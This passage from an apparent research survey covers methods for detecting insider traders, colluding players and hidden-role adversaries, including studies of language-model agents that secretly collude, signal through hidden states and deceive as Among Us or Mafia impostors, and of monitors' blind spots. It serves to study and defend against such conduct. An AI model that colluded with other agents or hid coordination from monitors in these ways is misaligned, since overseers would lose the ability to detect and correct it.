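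The group reports that its profile captures most of the egregious cases already in the press. This is reassuring, but it is a weaker check than a court verdict would be, because reporters probably noticed those accounts for being new, specialised and successful, which is close to how the profile selects accounts.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues used Polymarket's complete trading history to try to separate skill from luck in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026). Their test, as Nechepurenko describes it in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), keeps an account's choice of events, prices, bet sizes and timing, but randomly reverses the direction of its bets on each event. After 10,000 repetitions, the account counts as skilled if its real profit was higher than at least 95% of the simulated profits. About 3% of accounts passed.

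Profit alone was a poor guide to skill. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random simulations, The Jerusalem Post reports, and about 60% of the winners classed as lucky lost money on separate events. Of the accounts classed as skilled, 44% were classed as skilled again on separate events. Nobody chose these accounts for winning the second set of bets, so this result provides a check that the 69.9% win rate lacks.

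However, a very good basketball forecaster may pass the test. The test also excludes a soldier who opens an account to bet on one operation, because it requires an account to have bet on at least ten events. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule for one-off insiders, which looks for a recently created account that concentrates on one event, makes enough profit and then goes dormant.

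| Method | What it judges | Number flagged | Does winning help to get flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Ofir | A wallet's bets in one market | 210,718 | Yes |
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective, Orcas | A wallet | 556 | Yes |
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues, one-off insiders | An account | 1,950 | Yes |

These methods give different estimates of the scale of the problem, partly because they measure different things. None has a known false positive rate, because nobody knows which traders were innocent.

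### Charges since then

In April 2026, US prosecutors accused an army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, of using classified information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes this as the country's first criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. Prosecutors allege that he turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). He is due to stand trial in New York (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

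This case provides a partial check on the rule for one-off insiders, which flagged three accounts that bet on Maduro. The profit of the leading account matched the indictment to the dollar. The rule succeeded here, but this does not show how many of the other 1,947 accounts were innocent. The bettor was also not especially hard to trace. Mitts told Columbia Law School that the bettor had used a personal email address, and called the case "the exception, not the norm".

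In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million betting on the company's unreleased search rankings. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covered a case involving an accounting firm. Months earlier, the economist Rajiv Sethi had pointed to suspicious bets on the earnings of several companies that shared an auditor, as he recounts in *Trading on Violence*. It is unclear whether these were the same bets. By August, the federal regulator of prediction markets had brought charges in at least three cases, according to the journalist Gillison.

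Macey and Enriques argue that trading data can show that someone had an advantage but not that the person breached a duty in getting or using it, which a prosecutor has to prove. NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) reports that one trader made $316,346 from five bets on presidential pardons. Mitts said the odds of doing so by chance were "virtually zero", but added that the trader could have had the information without being an insider. Even if luck is ruled out, the trader may have relied on forecasting, gossip or theft, and the bets may look the same in each case.

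The Anti-Corruption Data Collective traced funds to try to name the people behind the wallets, but the transfers frequently led to a company that pools the funds of thousands of customers. Only an authority with the power to demand records could trace them further. For these observers, identification means finding the wallet, whether or not they can name the person behind it.

### Estimating what nobody caught

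Prosecutions show only the misconduct that somebody detected. To estimate the rest, economists use detection-controlled estimation, which Jonathan Feinstein introduced in a 1990 paper of that name. The method models committing an offence and being caught as separate events.

Let v be the probability that someone trades on inside information before a merger, and d the probability that the authorities catch them if they do. A merger then produces a recorded case with probability v × d. It produces no recorded case with probability 1 − v × d, either because nobody traded on inside information or because the authorities did not detect it. The researcher lets v depend on factors that might tempt an insider, such as the size of the expected price jump, and d on factors that might help the authorities, such as their budget. A computer then searches for the relationships that make the actual record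 most probable.

Patel and Putniņš applied this approach to US cases in *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* They estimated that there is at least four times as much insider trading as is prosecuted, and that it affects about one in five mergers. Katselas and Osborne (2025) estimated that insider trading affects 17.79% of Australian mergers and that the authorities detect 29.59% of these cases.

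Multiplying the two Australian figures gives 5.3%, the share of mergers with a detected case. Of the three numbers, only this one comes directly from the record. The same share would result if insider trading occurred in 10% of mergers and 53% of cases were detected, or if it occurred in half of all mergers and about 11% were detected. The model can distinguish between such explanations only by how the recorded rate varies from one merger to another.

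The choice can be difficult. Suppose insiders trade equally often in four groups of mergers, but regulators investigate each successive group more closely. The table compares two cases, with insiders trading in 18% or 36% of mergers. The detection rate rises from 11% to 50% at the lower trading rate and from about 6% to 25% at the higher one. In both cases, each increase in scrutiny multiplies the odds of detection by a constant factor.

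| Scrutiny | Recorded cases if insiders trade in 18% of mergers | Recorded cases if insiders trade in 36% of mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Low | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| High | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Highest | 9.0% | 9.0% |

One explanation involves twice as much insider trading as the other, yet the two produce nearly the same records. Distinguishing them reliably would take more than ten thousand mergers in each group, and a slightly different assumption about how scrutiny affects detection would make the records identical. So the estimate of hidden cases depends heavily on the relationship between scrutiny and detection, which nobody has observed directly.

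Researchers can rely less on the curve if they know of something that affects only the chance of being caught. A bigger budget for the regulator might be one such factor, but if insiders hear about it and trade less, it also affects the chance of illegal trading and can't be used to separate the two. The method also assumes that recorded cases are genuine and that undetected offenders respond to the same influences as detected ones. If some insiders use methods that no regulator catches, the record gives no basis for estimating their number, and the estimated total will be too low.

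Two decimal places therefore overstate the precision. The broad conclusion that prosecutors miss most insider trading is easier to believe, and the American and Australian studies agree on it. But the studies use the same kind of model, so a mistaken assumption could affect both.

### Traders who choose their moment

Studies of traders whose private information later became known show what observers miss. For *Chasing Private Information* (2019), Marcin Kacperczyk and Emiliano Pagnotta collected more than 5,000 trades from US insider-trading cases and checked whether standard warning signs had appeared on the same days.

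One common sign of informed trading is a wide bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer will buy a share and the higher price at which they will sell it. Dealers lose money to people who know more than they do, so they should widen the spread when they suspect such people are trading. Another sign is a large price impact, which is how far an order moves the price. This is known as Kyle's lambda, after the model of insider trading described earlier, and it should be larger when orders are likely to contain information.

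Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that spreads were narrower than usual on days when the insiders traded, so an observer who waited for spreads to widen would have looked at the wrong days. Trading volume and volatility were unusually high, and prices moved in the direction of the secret information. The insiders tended to choose days when many other people were trading, which made their orders easier to absorb.

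Traders who end up in court may not be typical, because something about their trades may have given them away. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta checked for this using cases that began with whistleblower tips, since those investigations did not need suspicious trading to start. The sample is most likely biased towards conspicuous traders, so if even they left no sign in the spread, those who were never caught probably didn't either.

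*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) studies legal trades, so its data do not depend on anyone being caught. Activist investors buy a large stake in a company and then press it to change, which usually raises the share price. Their plan is private information until they announce it. US law requires investors who acquire more than 5% of a company to disclose their stake and list their trades over the previous 60 days. These disclosures show exactly when investors with valuable private information were buying.

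On the days when activists bought, prices rose, but the standard measures of informed trading were lower than usual. The activists chose days when shares were easy to buy. They also used limit orders, which offer to buy at a stated price and wait for a seller, whereas the measures are designed to detect traders who accept whatever price is available. Real informed traders can wait for times when there is more random trading, but in the basic theory the amount is the same in every round.

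Bettors who overpay may also conceal informed traders in prediction markets. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million trades to compare Kalshi markets about a single name, such as one company, with markets on broader subjects. Informed orders had a larger price impact in the single-name markets, but spreads were only modestly wider. Bettors there systematically overpay for "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". Market makers' profits from these bettors cover their losses to informed traders, so they have less need to widen the spread.

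An observer could look for the new pattern, such as unusually large purchases on busy days with narrow spreads. But busy days are common, and most big buyers on them have no inside information. Insiders also adjust to enforcement. In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied 530 investigations by the US securities regulator and found that when expected penalties rose, insiders traded earlier, less aggressively, and on more valuable tips. A screen for large bets just before the news would therefore be more likely to miss the insiders who most fear prosecution.

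## Detecting players who secretly work together

Two agents can share a covert objective. In the online shop, one agent might weaken the login check while another, a code reviewer, approves the change. Editing the login page and approving edits are both ordinary work, so each agent's log may look normal by itself. The evidence is in how the two treat each other. For instance, the reviewer may be strict with eight colleagues but lenient with the one who weakened the login check.

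An observer who checks pairs of agents has many more suspects than one who checks agents individually. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If only one pair among the 1,000 agents were colluding, a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would flag about 5,000 of them. If colluding groups could be any size from two up, ten agents would form 1,013 possible groups.

### Who helps whom

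Collusion is against the rules of poker, but two players can collude using only individually legal moves. For example, one might raise whenever the other does, regardless of their own cards, to make a third player fold. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) proposed a way to detect such pairs without a list of known tricks. It relies only on the definition of collusion as players benefiting each other at the expense of everyone else.

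The method needs a full record of each hand, including the face-down cards, which a poker site has but the players do not. It also needs an estimate of each player's expected winnings at every point. Mazrooei and colleagues calculated what each player would win on average if everyone played the rest of the hand by the same fixed strategy. The method then goes through the record one action at a time. If a raise by B increases A's expected winnings from 3 chips to 5, the raise adds +2 to B's effect on A. Adding up these effects produces a collusion table.

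This example uses invented numbers, in chips, for one short session:

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck of the cards | Total won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +6 | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| B | +5 | −2 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −4 | −4 | +5 | +4 | +1 |

Each column adds up to zero because one player's gain is another's loss. A and B helped each other and hurt C, but C had better cards and still finished ahead of A. An observer who looked only at the winnings would have no reason to suspect A and B.

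Mazrooei and colleagues use the table to score each pair in two ways. Total impact adds up the effects the two players had on themselves and each other. A and B score −1 + 6 + 5 − 2 = 8, A and C score −2, and B and C score −4. Marginal impact measures how much better each player treated their partner than everyone else. A's actions were worth 9 more chips to B than to C, and B's were worth 10 more to A than to C, so the pair scores 19. The other two pairs score −8 and −11.

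Total impact includes what players win for themselves, so two skilled players can get a high score without helping each other. Marginal impact leaves out those winnings, but it goes up whenever players treat one opponent better than another, whatever the reason.

### Fourteen poker players

The researchers knew of no suitable record of human games with known colluders, so they simulated 14 players of a simplified, three-player form of Texas Hold'em. The players were of seven types, each with a strong and a weak version. One strong pair and one weak pair colluded, and each colluder valued its partner's winnings at 90% of its own. Four others were "accidental colluders", which always helped whoever sat on their left or always helped whoever sat on their right. Every possible trio played a million hands.

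The weak colluders lost money overall, so a list of the biggest winners would not have included them. Mazrooei and colleagues ranked all 91 pairs by both scores, using two strategies to estimate expected winnings.

| Strategy behind the estimates | Score | Rank of strong colluders | Rank of weak colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong player's | Total impact | 1 | 2 |
| A strong player's | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
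| Unlike any player's | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
| Unlike any player's | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |

Pairs of accidental colluders filled the remaining places in the top four every time. These four pairs scored well above the other 87, but the scores did not separate deliberate colluders from accidental ones. Mazrooei and colleagues compare the method to screening, which would help investigators decide whom to examine first.

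The colluders stayed in the top four with only 100,000 hands per trio. The researchers point out that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. However, each pair's score combined 12 trios, so it drew on at least 1.2 million hands that the two had played together. At 400,000 hands a year, two professionals would need three years at the same table to play that many.

The method also requires a game with a score. The shop has no score, so nobody can say how much an approval benefits the agent whose edit was approved.

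### When one player's moves predict another's

A second test requires no estimate of winnings. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measure the mutual information between two players' actions, meaning how much one player's action reveals about the other's:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of rounds in which the first player chooses x and the second chooses y, p(x) is the share in which the first chooses x, and p(y) is the share in which the second chooses y. If the players choose independently, the mutual information is zero.

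Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors each choose every move a third of the time, but secretly agree to make the same move in 30% of rounds and choose independently in the rest. They then match in 53% of rounds instead of 33%, and their mutual information is 0.12 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if they always matched. A test that examined each player's move frequencies separately would miss this, because both still play every move equally often.

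Bonjour and colleagues report that their method detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock, paper, scissors and also works in poker. In less controlled settings, mutual information can be high without collusion. If two agents in the shop both start work whenever a test fails, their actions will be correlated even if neither knows about the other. The observer could compare only moments with similar circumstances, but this requires a longer log that includes whatever the agents were responding to.

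Mutual information between colluders' actions can also be zero. If two firms agree to always charge the same high price, their prices never vary, so knowing one firm's price doesn't help predict the other's.

### Rival teams that land together

*Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses data on real players of an online game in which 20 teams fight until only one is left. Opponents cannot talk to each other within the game, but some agree elsewhere to leave each other alone and attack everyone else.

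The researchers described each pair of opponents by how close together they landed at the start, how close their finishing positions were, how many matches they had shared, how many of those were consecutive, and whether they had also been teammates. They then used Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a pair as unusual if only a few splits are needed to separate it from the rest.

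In three days of data on 173,603 players, the algorithm flagged 288 pairs. The game's designers checked the 20 most unusual and judged 14 to be probable colluders. In a second dataset, covering 128,342 players over two days, the algorithm flagged 56 pairs, and the designers judged 16 of the top 20 to be probable colluders. Together, that is 75% of the 40 pairs they checked, which is impressive for such rare behaviour. Greige and colleagues do not report how many of the other flagged pairs were colluding, and nobody knows how many colluders the algorithm missed. The designers based their judgements mainly on consecutive matches and repeated close finishes, which the algorithm had also used, so some agreement was to be expected.

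Some errors show that unusual behaviour is not always collusive. The algorithm flagged pairs who finished more than 14 places apart, although colluders try to finish close together. Two of the top five pairs in the first dataset had faced each other 18 times and had also been teammates, but their results were too far apart for the designers to confirm collusion.

Greige and colleagues calculate that two given teams have a 0.00094 probability of finishing next to each other in the top ten in three matches out of five. The first dataset contains 347,890 pairs of opponents, so if every pair had played five matches together, about 330 would do this by chance. The number would be higher among skilled teams, which reach the top ten more often than the calculation assumes.

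### Favours that nobody arranged

Players may also consistently help each other without having agreed to. Evidence comes from computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two programs repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the 2004 and 2005 tournaments, each program earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

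*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Slany and Kienreich's competition entries, some of which colluded. Subordinate programs recognised their leader by its sequence of moves, then let it exploit them and defected against everyone else. Slany and Kienreich also came a close second in a league for individual programs, and they examined the logs to see whether the winner had received secret help.

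Two of the lowest-scoring programs appeared to be colluding with the winner, because they kept cooperating while it defected against them but did not do this for tit for tat, a standard program that copies its opponent's last move. However, they had given the same help to Slany and Kienreich's own program, which had no arrangement with them. Both leading programs tried to recover from occasional mistakes by their opponents, and these attempts had apparently triggered the helpful behaviour by accident. Slany and Kienreich concluded that their suspicion was most likely wrong, and that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when other programs have such simple triggers.

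In that case the help went only one way, and the programs giving it were playing badly, but programs that play well can also help each other. Two copies of tit for tat cooperate throughout and earn 3 points a round each, whereas they soon earn only 1 a round against a program that always defects. In a field full of defectors, marginal impact would flag the two copies as colluders, although each is responding sensibly to its opponent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that collusion can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents, and is easier when a small group of them meet repeatedly and can observe one another.

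Algorithms that learn by playing may come to collude without anyone intending it. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that in a prisoner's dilemma, two learning algorithms will never find collusion optimal if their actions are entirely uncorrelated. So a lack of correlation is some evidence that players with no prior agreement aren't colluding, but correlated actions don't prove collusion.

The objection is weaker in poker, where one player's gain is always a loss to others, so an honest player has little reason to keep helping one particular opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation benefits both players, so everyone has a reason to seek it. Collusion is harder still to detect in the shop, because the agents' job is to help each other, and favours become suspicious only if they harm the owner or the customers.

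Comparing how an agent treats different partners can help distinguish deliberate collusion from accidental collusion. The two tournament suspects gave the same help to two programs that played similarly, which suggests a habit rather than an agreement. In poker, an observer could examine the hands from each seating order separately. Deliberate colluders would help their partner from any seat, while accidental ones would help whoever sat beside them. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because Slany and Kienreich found that a colluding subordinate can mistake a stranger for its leader.

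Slany and Kienreich proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs collude, even with access to their source code. In their formal definition, two programs collude if, after a given number of moves, one produces a run of defections while the other produces a run of cooperations. They construct a player that first runs an unrelated program and starts making moves only if that program finishes. To decide whether this player will collude, an observer would have to decide whether the unrelated program ever finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

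This result applies to programs that might run forever. An observer with a finite log, such as the 200 rounds of a typical tournament game, can check it for the pattern in moments. The formal definition also covers any program that always defects or always cooperates, whatever its author intended. In practice, the observer can already see the pattern and needs to know the reason for it. More computing power would help in searching for large groups, since 40 agents can form over a trillion different groups, but it cannot reveal a motive that the log does not contain.

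Probing can provide better evidence. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) consider an observer who designs the games and offers one agent the chance to give up 1 point so that another receives 2. The agent accepts only if it shares its winnings with the recipient. By making many such offers at once and repeatedly halving each agent's list of possible partners, the observer can identify every coalition among n agents in log₂ n + 2 rounds, which is about five rounds for ten agents and 12 for 1,000. The result assumes that agents always choose what is best for their coalition in the current game, but a coalition that recognised the test would have a reason to refuse. In the shop, the owner could show the reviewer the same flawed edit under different agents' names.

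### Reading the agents' internal states

Language-model agents make pacts of this kind. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a bluffing game in which agents with access to a secret channel promised not to challenge each other's plays, although they had not been prompted to. Anyone reading the channel would notice this at once, but an observer of the public game would see only that one player never challenged another, which is the sort of favour a collusion table records.

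*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the NARCBench benchmark to test detection when the private channel is inaccessible. Four agents work on a task, and in half of the runs some of them have a secret plan. In one set of tasks they vote as a committee. In another they play blackjack, where one colluder counts cards and uses table talk to signal when its partner should bet more.

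Language models that read the blackjack transcripts could not tell the colluding runs from the honest ones unless they had examples of that type of signal. With examples from the committee tasks instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. Detectors that read the agents' activations did far better, though they were trained only on the committee tasks. The best detector for each of four models had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

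The players' actions may have been more revealing than their talk. Rose and colleagues measured collusion in the blackjack games by checking whether bets followed the card count. An observer with a log of the cards and bets could run this check too, but a player counting cards alone would leave the same pattern.

These activation detectors needed examples of collusion to learn from. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) introduces J-PACT, which detects collusion without such examples. It uses each agent's activations to find words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it produces them. It then looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the team. The table gives the average AUROC across four models.

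| NARCBench tasks | Detector trained on examples | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

J-PACT was little better than chance when agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers. Honest agents with related jobs also share concepts, and the method had only one observation of each agent in these tasks.

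J-PACT is also better at detecting collusion than at identifying the colluders. In a team of four, it can divide the agents into the correct pairs but cannot tell which pair is colluding. The highest-scoring pair was either the colluding pair or the two remaining agents in 99% of the committee runs that it flagged and in all of the blackjack runs, compared with 33% for random guessing.

*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass internal states directly to each other, leaving no message for an observer to read. The agents bid in auctions, and some belong to a cartel that tries to keep prices low. A monitor checks whether a transmitted state is unusual, whether it pushes the receiver towards lower bids, and whether it contains features that are rare in normal communication. Its average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family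 and 0.854 when they came from different families. In this controlled test, the researchers supplied the secret signal and told the receiver to expect one.

Neither paper tests a detector that uses only text or actions. Every detector that Molinari and Bettineschi compare reads activations. The second part of the auction monitor comes closest to using behaviour, because it compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible bid with those from a matched run, ideally one in which the secret state was blocked. By itself, this part had an AUROC of 1.000 in every simulated market of 25 to 100 bidders. An ordinary log doesn't allow this comparison, because it contains only the bid the agent made and no matched run.

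The high scores therefore show that the internal states were sufficient to detect collusion, but not that the actions were insufficient. In three of the four model families that Kaur and colleagues tested, colluders made low bids between 56 and 63 percentage points more often than independent bidders. If an agent's bids were independent of one another and an observer knew both rates, about two dozen bids would be enough to classify the agent with 99% accuracy. In the fourth family the gap was 17 points, and the observer could need hundreds of bids. A bidder may also bid low because it does not want the item much.

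In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested their detectors on collusion that arose without instructions, where the detectors worked only partially. In one such environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

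## Games with hidden roles

To find out how often an observer accuses the right agent, a researcher has to know which agents were covert. Traders' motives rarely come to light, but in games such as Mafia, Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, the rules secretly assign a few players to work against the rest. Whoever runs the game knows every role and can mark each accusation right or wrong. The covert players have a reason to hide, and the others to look for them. Computers can also play a game thousands of times with different players in the covert roles.

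These games provide different kinds of evidence. Mafia and Werewolf are much the same game, and consist almost entirely of talking and voting. In Among Us, players also move around a map, so they can compare what someone says with where they saw that person. As Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser point out in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), the only secrets in Avalon are the players' roles and who decided to sabotage a mission. Everyone can tell when a mission has been sabotaged, but the other players have to work out who did it.

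### One round of Mafia

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a ten-player version of Mafia with two mafia and eight bystanders. The mafia know each other, while bystanders know only their own roles.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the mafia. The round starts with a day, when all ten players talk for two and a half minutes. Dev says Ben is too quiet, and Ben says he suspects Carla. Everyone then votes in public, Carla gets the most votes and leaves the game, and the others learn that she was a bystander. At night, Ana and Ben confer in private for a minute to choose a bystander to kill, and they pick Dev. The next day begins with eight players, and the game continues until both mafia are out or the mafia make up at least half of the remaining players.

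The six remaining bystanders now know what everyone said, who voted for Carla, and that the mafia chose to kill Dev. None of this evidence is conclusive, since several bystanders also voted for Carla, and the mafia may have killed Dev to throw suspicion on somebody he hadn't accused.

### Players that cannot talk

Aitchison and colleagues built a game called Rescue the General, whose players are soldiers who can only move and shoot. In the main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes two of them working together. One red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier only wants to cut wood. Blue soldiers cannot see which team anyone else is on and have a view of only five tiles.

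The researchers trained neural networks to play all the roles. In half of the training runs, they gave the red soldier a bonus for actions that would make the others less likely to think it was red. Blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.707 to each player's true role against ordinary opponents and 0.617 against those trained to deceive. A blue soldier who relied only on the known size of each team would score 0.659.

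Aitchison and colleagues conclude that blue soldiers facing a deceptive opponent did worse than if they had observed nothing. The evidence is weak, because each figure comes from only four training runs and has a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08. Both ranges include 0.659, so it isn't clear that watching the others helped blue soldiers in either case.

The green soldier also learned to disguise its role, although it received no bonus for doing so. The researchers suspect that red soldiers had started posing as green, which made blue soldiers hostile to anyone who looked green. An innocent agent may therefore also have reasons to hide its role.

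*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) adds voting to a game without speech. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote starts when a crewmate sees the beam from outside its range, or after 200 time steps without a vote. Voting lasts 25 steps, and at each step players can see how everyone voted in the previous step and change their own vote. Any player with at least half of the final votes goes to jail, and the crewmates win if that player is the impostor.

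In one example, the impostor follows the pink crewmate and fires at it but misses. The others know that one of the two probably fired, but not which, and they jail pink. The impostor then follows the green crewmate and misses again. This time green votes for the impostor at almost every step. The impostor votes for green at first and then for blue, while blue wastes its vote on pink, who is already in jail. Eventually the purple crewmate also votes for the impostor, and two of the four votes are enough for the crewmates to win.

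Kopparapu and colleagues first trained a standard type of agent ten times, and each time the impostor ended up winning most games by freezing other players. They then used the true roles during training, though not during play, partly to train the agents to predict each other's roles. In ten runs with these agents, crewmates came to win mainly by voting in three and by collecting fuel in two, while the impostor still dominated the other five. The crewmates' predictions improved early in the runs they went on to win. By the end, the predictions were about equally good in all the runs, presumably because the impostors had improved too.

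The same network played the impostor in every game of a run, with only its colour changing. The crewmates may therefore have learned to recognise that network's behaviour, which would not help them against a new impostor.

### Updating a belief after each move

Do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *It Is Among Us*, propose a method that needs no training on past games. They call it Bayesian Adversary Estimation. The observer is a member of a team that collects boxes on a grid, and it knows that one teammate is an impostor who wants the team to collect as few as possible. The method has four steps:

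1. Give every teammate the same probability of being the impostor.
2. Simulate many possible continuations of the game. In each one, pick a teammate to play the impostor, choosing likelier suspects more often. From the results, estimate Q(a), the reward the team can expect if the impostor takes action a.
3. Turn these values into a score for how well each action fits an impostor: 1 − Q(a) / ΣQ, where the sum runs over all the available actions. The worse an action is for the team, the higher its score.
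4. Watch what each teammate really does, multiply its probability by the score for that action, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Then return to step 2.

In the paper's example, three teammates can each go left or right. The simulations give left a value of 0.891 and right a value of 0.321. The values add up to 1.212, so the score is 1 − 0.891/1.212 = 0.265 for left and 1 − 0.321/1.212 = 0.735 for right. Teammates 1 and 2 go left, and teammate 3 goes right.

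| Teammate | Action | Probability before | Score for the action | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.333 | 0.265 | 0.088 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Left | 0.333 | 0.265 | 0.088 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Right | 0.333 | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.58 |

If all three repeated these moves and the scores stayed the same, the probability for teammate 3 would rise to 79% and then to 91%.

This is a shortcut, because a full application of Bayes' theorem would also use the probability of an innocent teammate making each move. If innocent teammates went left 73.5% of the time, for example, the first round of moves alone would raise the probability for teammate 3 to 79%. If innocent teammates went right as often as impostors did, the moves would be no evidence, but the method would still update to 58%. The method also penalises any action that is bad for the team, so it could misclassify an incompetent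 teammate as hostile.

Do Carmo Alves and colleagues ran the method 50 times in each of four settings and recorded the average probability it gave to the real impostor.

| Setting | Suspects | Chance | Bayesian Adversary Estimation | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, one box | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Larger grid, five boxes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| More teammates | 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
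| More teammates, boxes that need cooperation | 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

These results come entirely from moves, so they show that moves contain some information about who the impostor is. But with four suspects, the observer's advantage over chance is small, even with prior knowledge of its teammates' skill and usual behaviour. One competing method stayed at chance because it updates its estimates only when a suspect completes a task, and the impostor never completed any.

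The researchers acknowledge that the method struggles when innocent and hostile agents mostly take the same actions. Their impostor also did not try to mislead the observer, because it planned as though nobody was looking for it. They leave impostors that account for being watched to future work.

### Language models as players

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game *Among Us*, with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates do tasks around a spaceship, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

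Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used the Elo system from chess to rate 18 models separately as impostors and as crewmates across 2,054 games. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were rated much higher than other models as impostors, but no higher as crewmates. The researchers took this as a sign that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection.

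However, the ratings depend only on who won. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by surviving until time runs out without misleading anyone. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) therefore asked the players before and after each discussion whom they suspected. The study covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with how well it detected impostors (0.81), but its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with how well it deceived others (0.22).

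When beliefs are measured directly, the trend Golechha and Garriga-Alonso described seems to reverse. Among open-weight models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro also outperformed their makers' smaller models at detection, while the difference in deception was negligible. Direct measurements of belief are the better evidence on detection, because winning reflects it only indirectly.

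Mirakhor's crewmates had considerable help. The simulator compared players' claims with its own log and could alert listeners when it detected a lie. Mirakhor also gave each player a structured record of its own movements. In earlier versions of the game, models often claimed to have been in rooms they had never visited, even when they were innocent, and the record cut the rate of these errors from well over 20% to 7.8%. An observer who catches an agent giving a false account of its actions therefore can't assume that the agent has a covert objective, since it may just have a poor memory.

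Speech clearly affects these games. Mirakhor organised each discussion into stages, and removing the stages lowered crewmates' accuracy at ejecting impostors by 21.6 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the two impostors' internal activations to make them more honest. The unaltered crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to about 95% with one steering method and 80% with another. Dishonesty evidently protects impostors, but win rates don't show whether the crewmates won by identifying them or because the impostors became less effective at killing.

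In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional version of Among Us and labelled the impostors' deceptive acts both during play and in meetings. What impostors did between meetings contributed more to their wins than what they said. The clearest difference between winning and losing impostors was how much they behaved like ordinary crewmates. Someone who reads only the meeting transcripts therefore misses much of the deception, but even someone who sees the movements may struggle to tell an impostor's from a crewmate's.

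Golechha and Garriga-Alonso got much higher scores by applying simple classifiers to a model's internal activations. The classifiers, trained on other examples of dishonesty, reached AUROCs of up to 0.99 at recognising deception in the game. However, an impostor's prompt includes the name of its role, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may partly be detecting that name.

### Naming the mafia from a transcript

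An outside judge can also read the record of a game and name the covert players. Kao and colleagues compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people recruited online. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcript of each game up to a certain day, with the roles of ejected players removed, and asked it to name the two mafia. The table shows how often it named at least one correctly. The last column shows the calculated rate for random guessing in a ten-player game, where the guesser picks two names but leaves out the victims of earlier nights, who must be innocent.

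| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Random guess, leaving out victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% | 38% |
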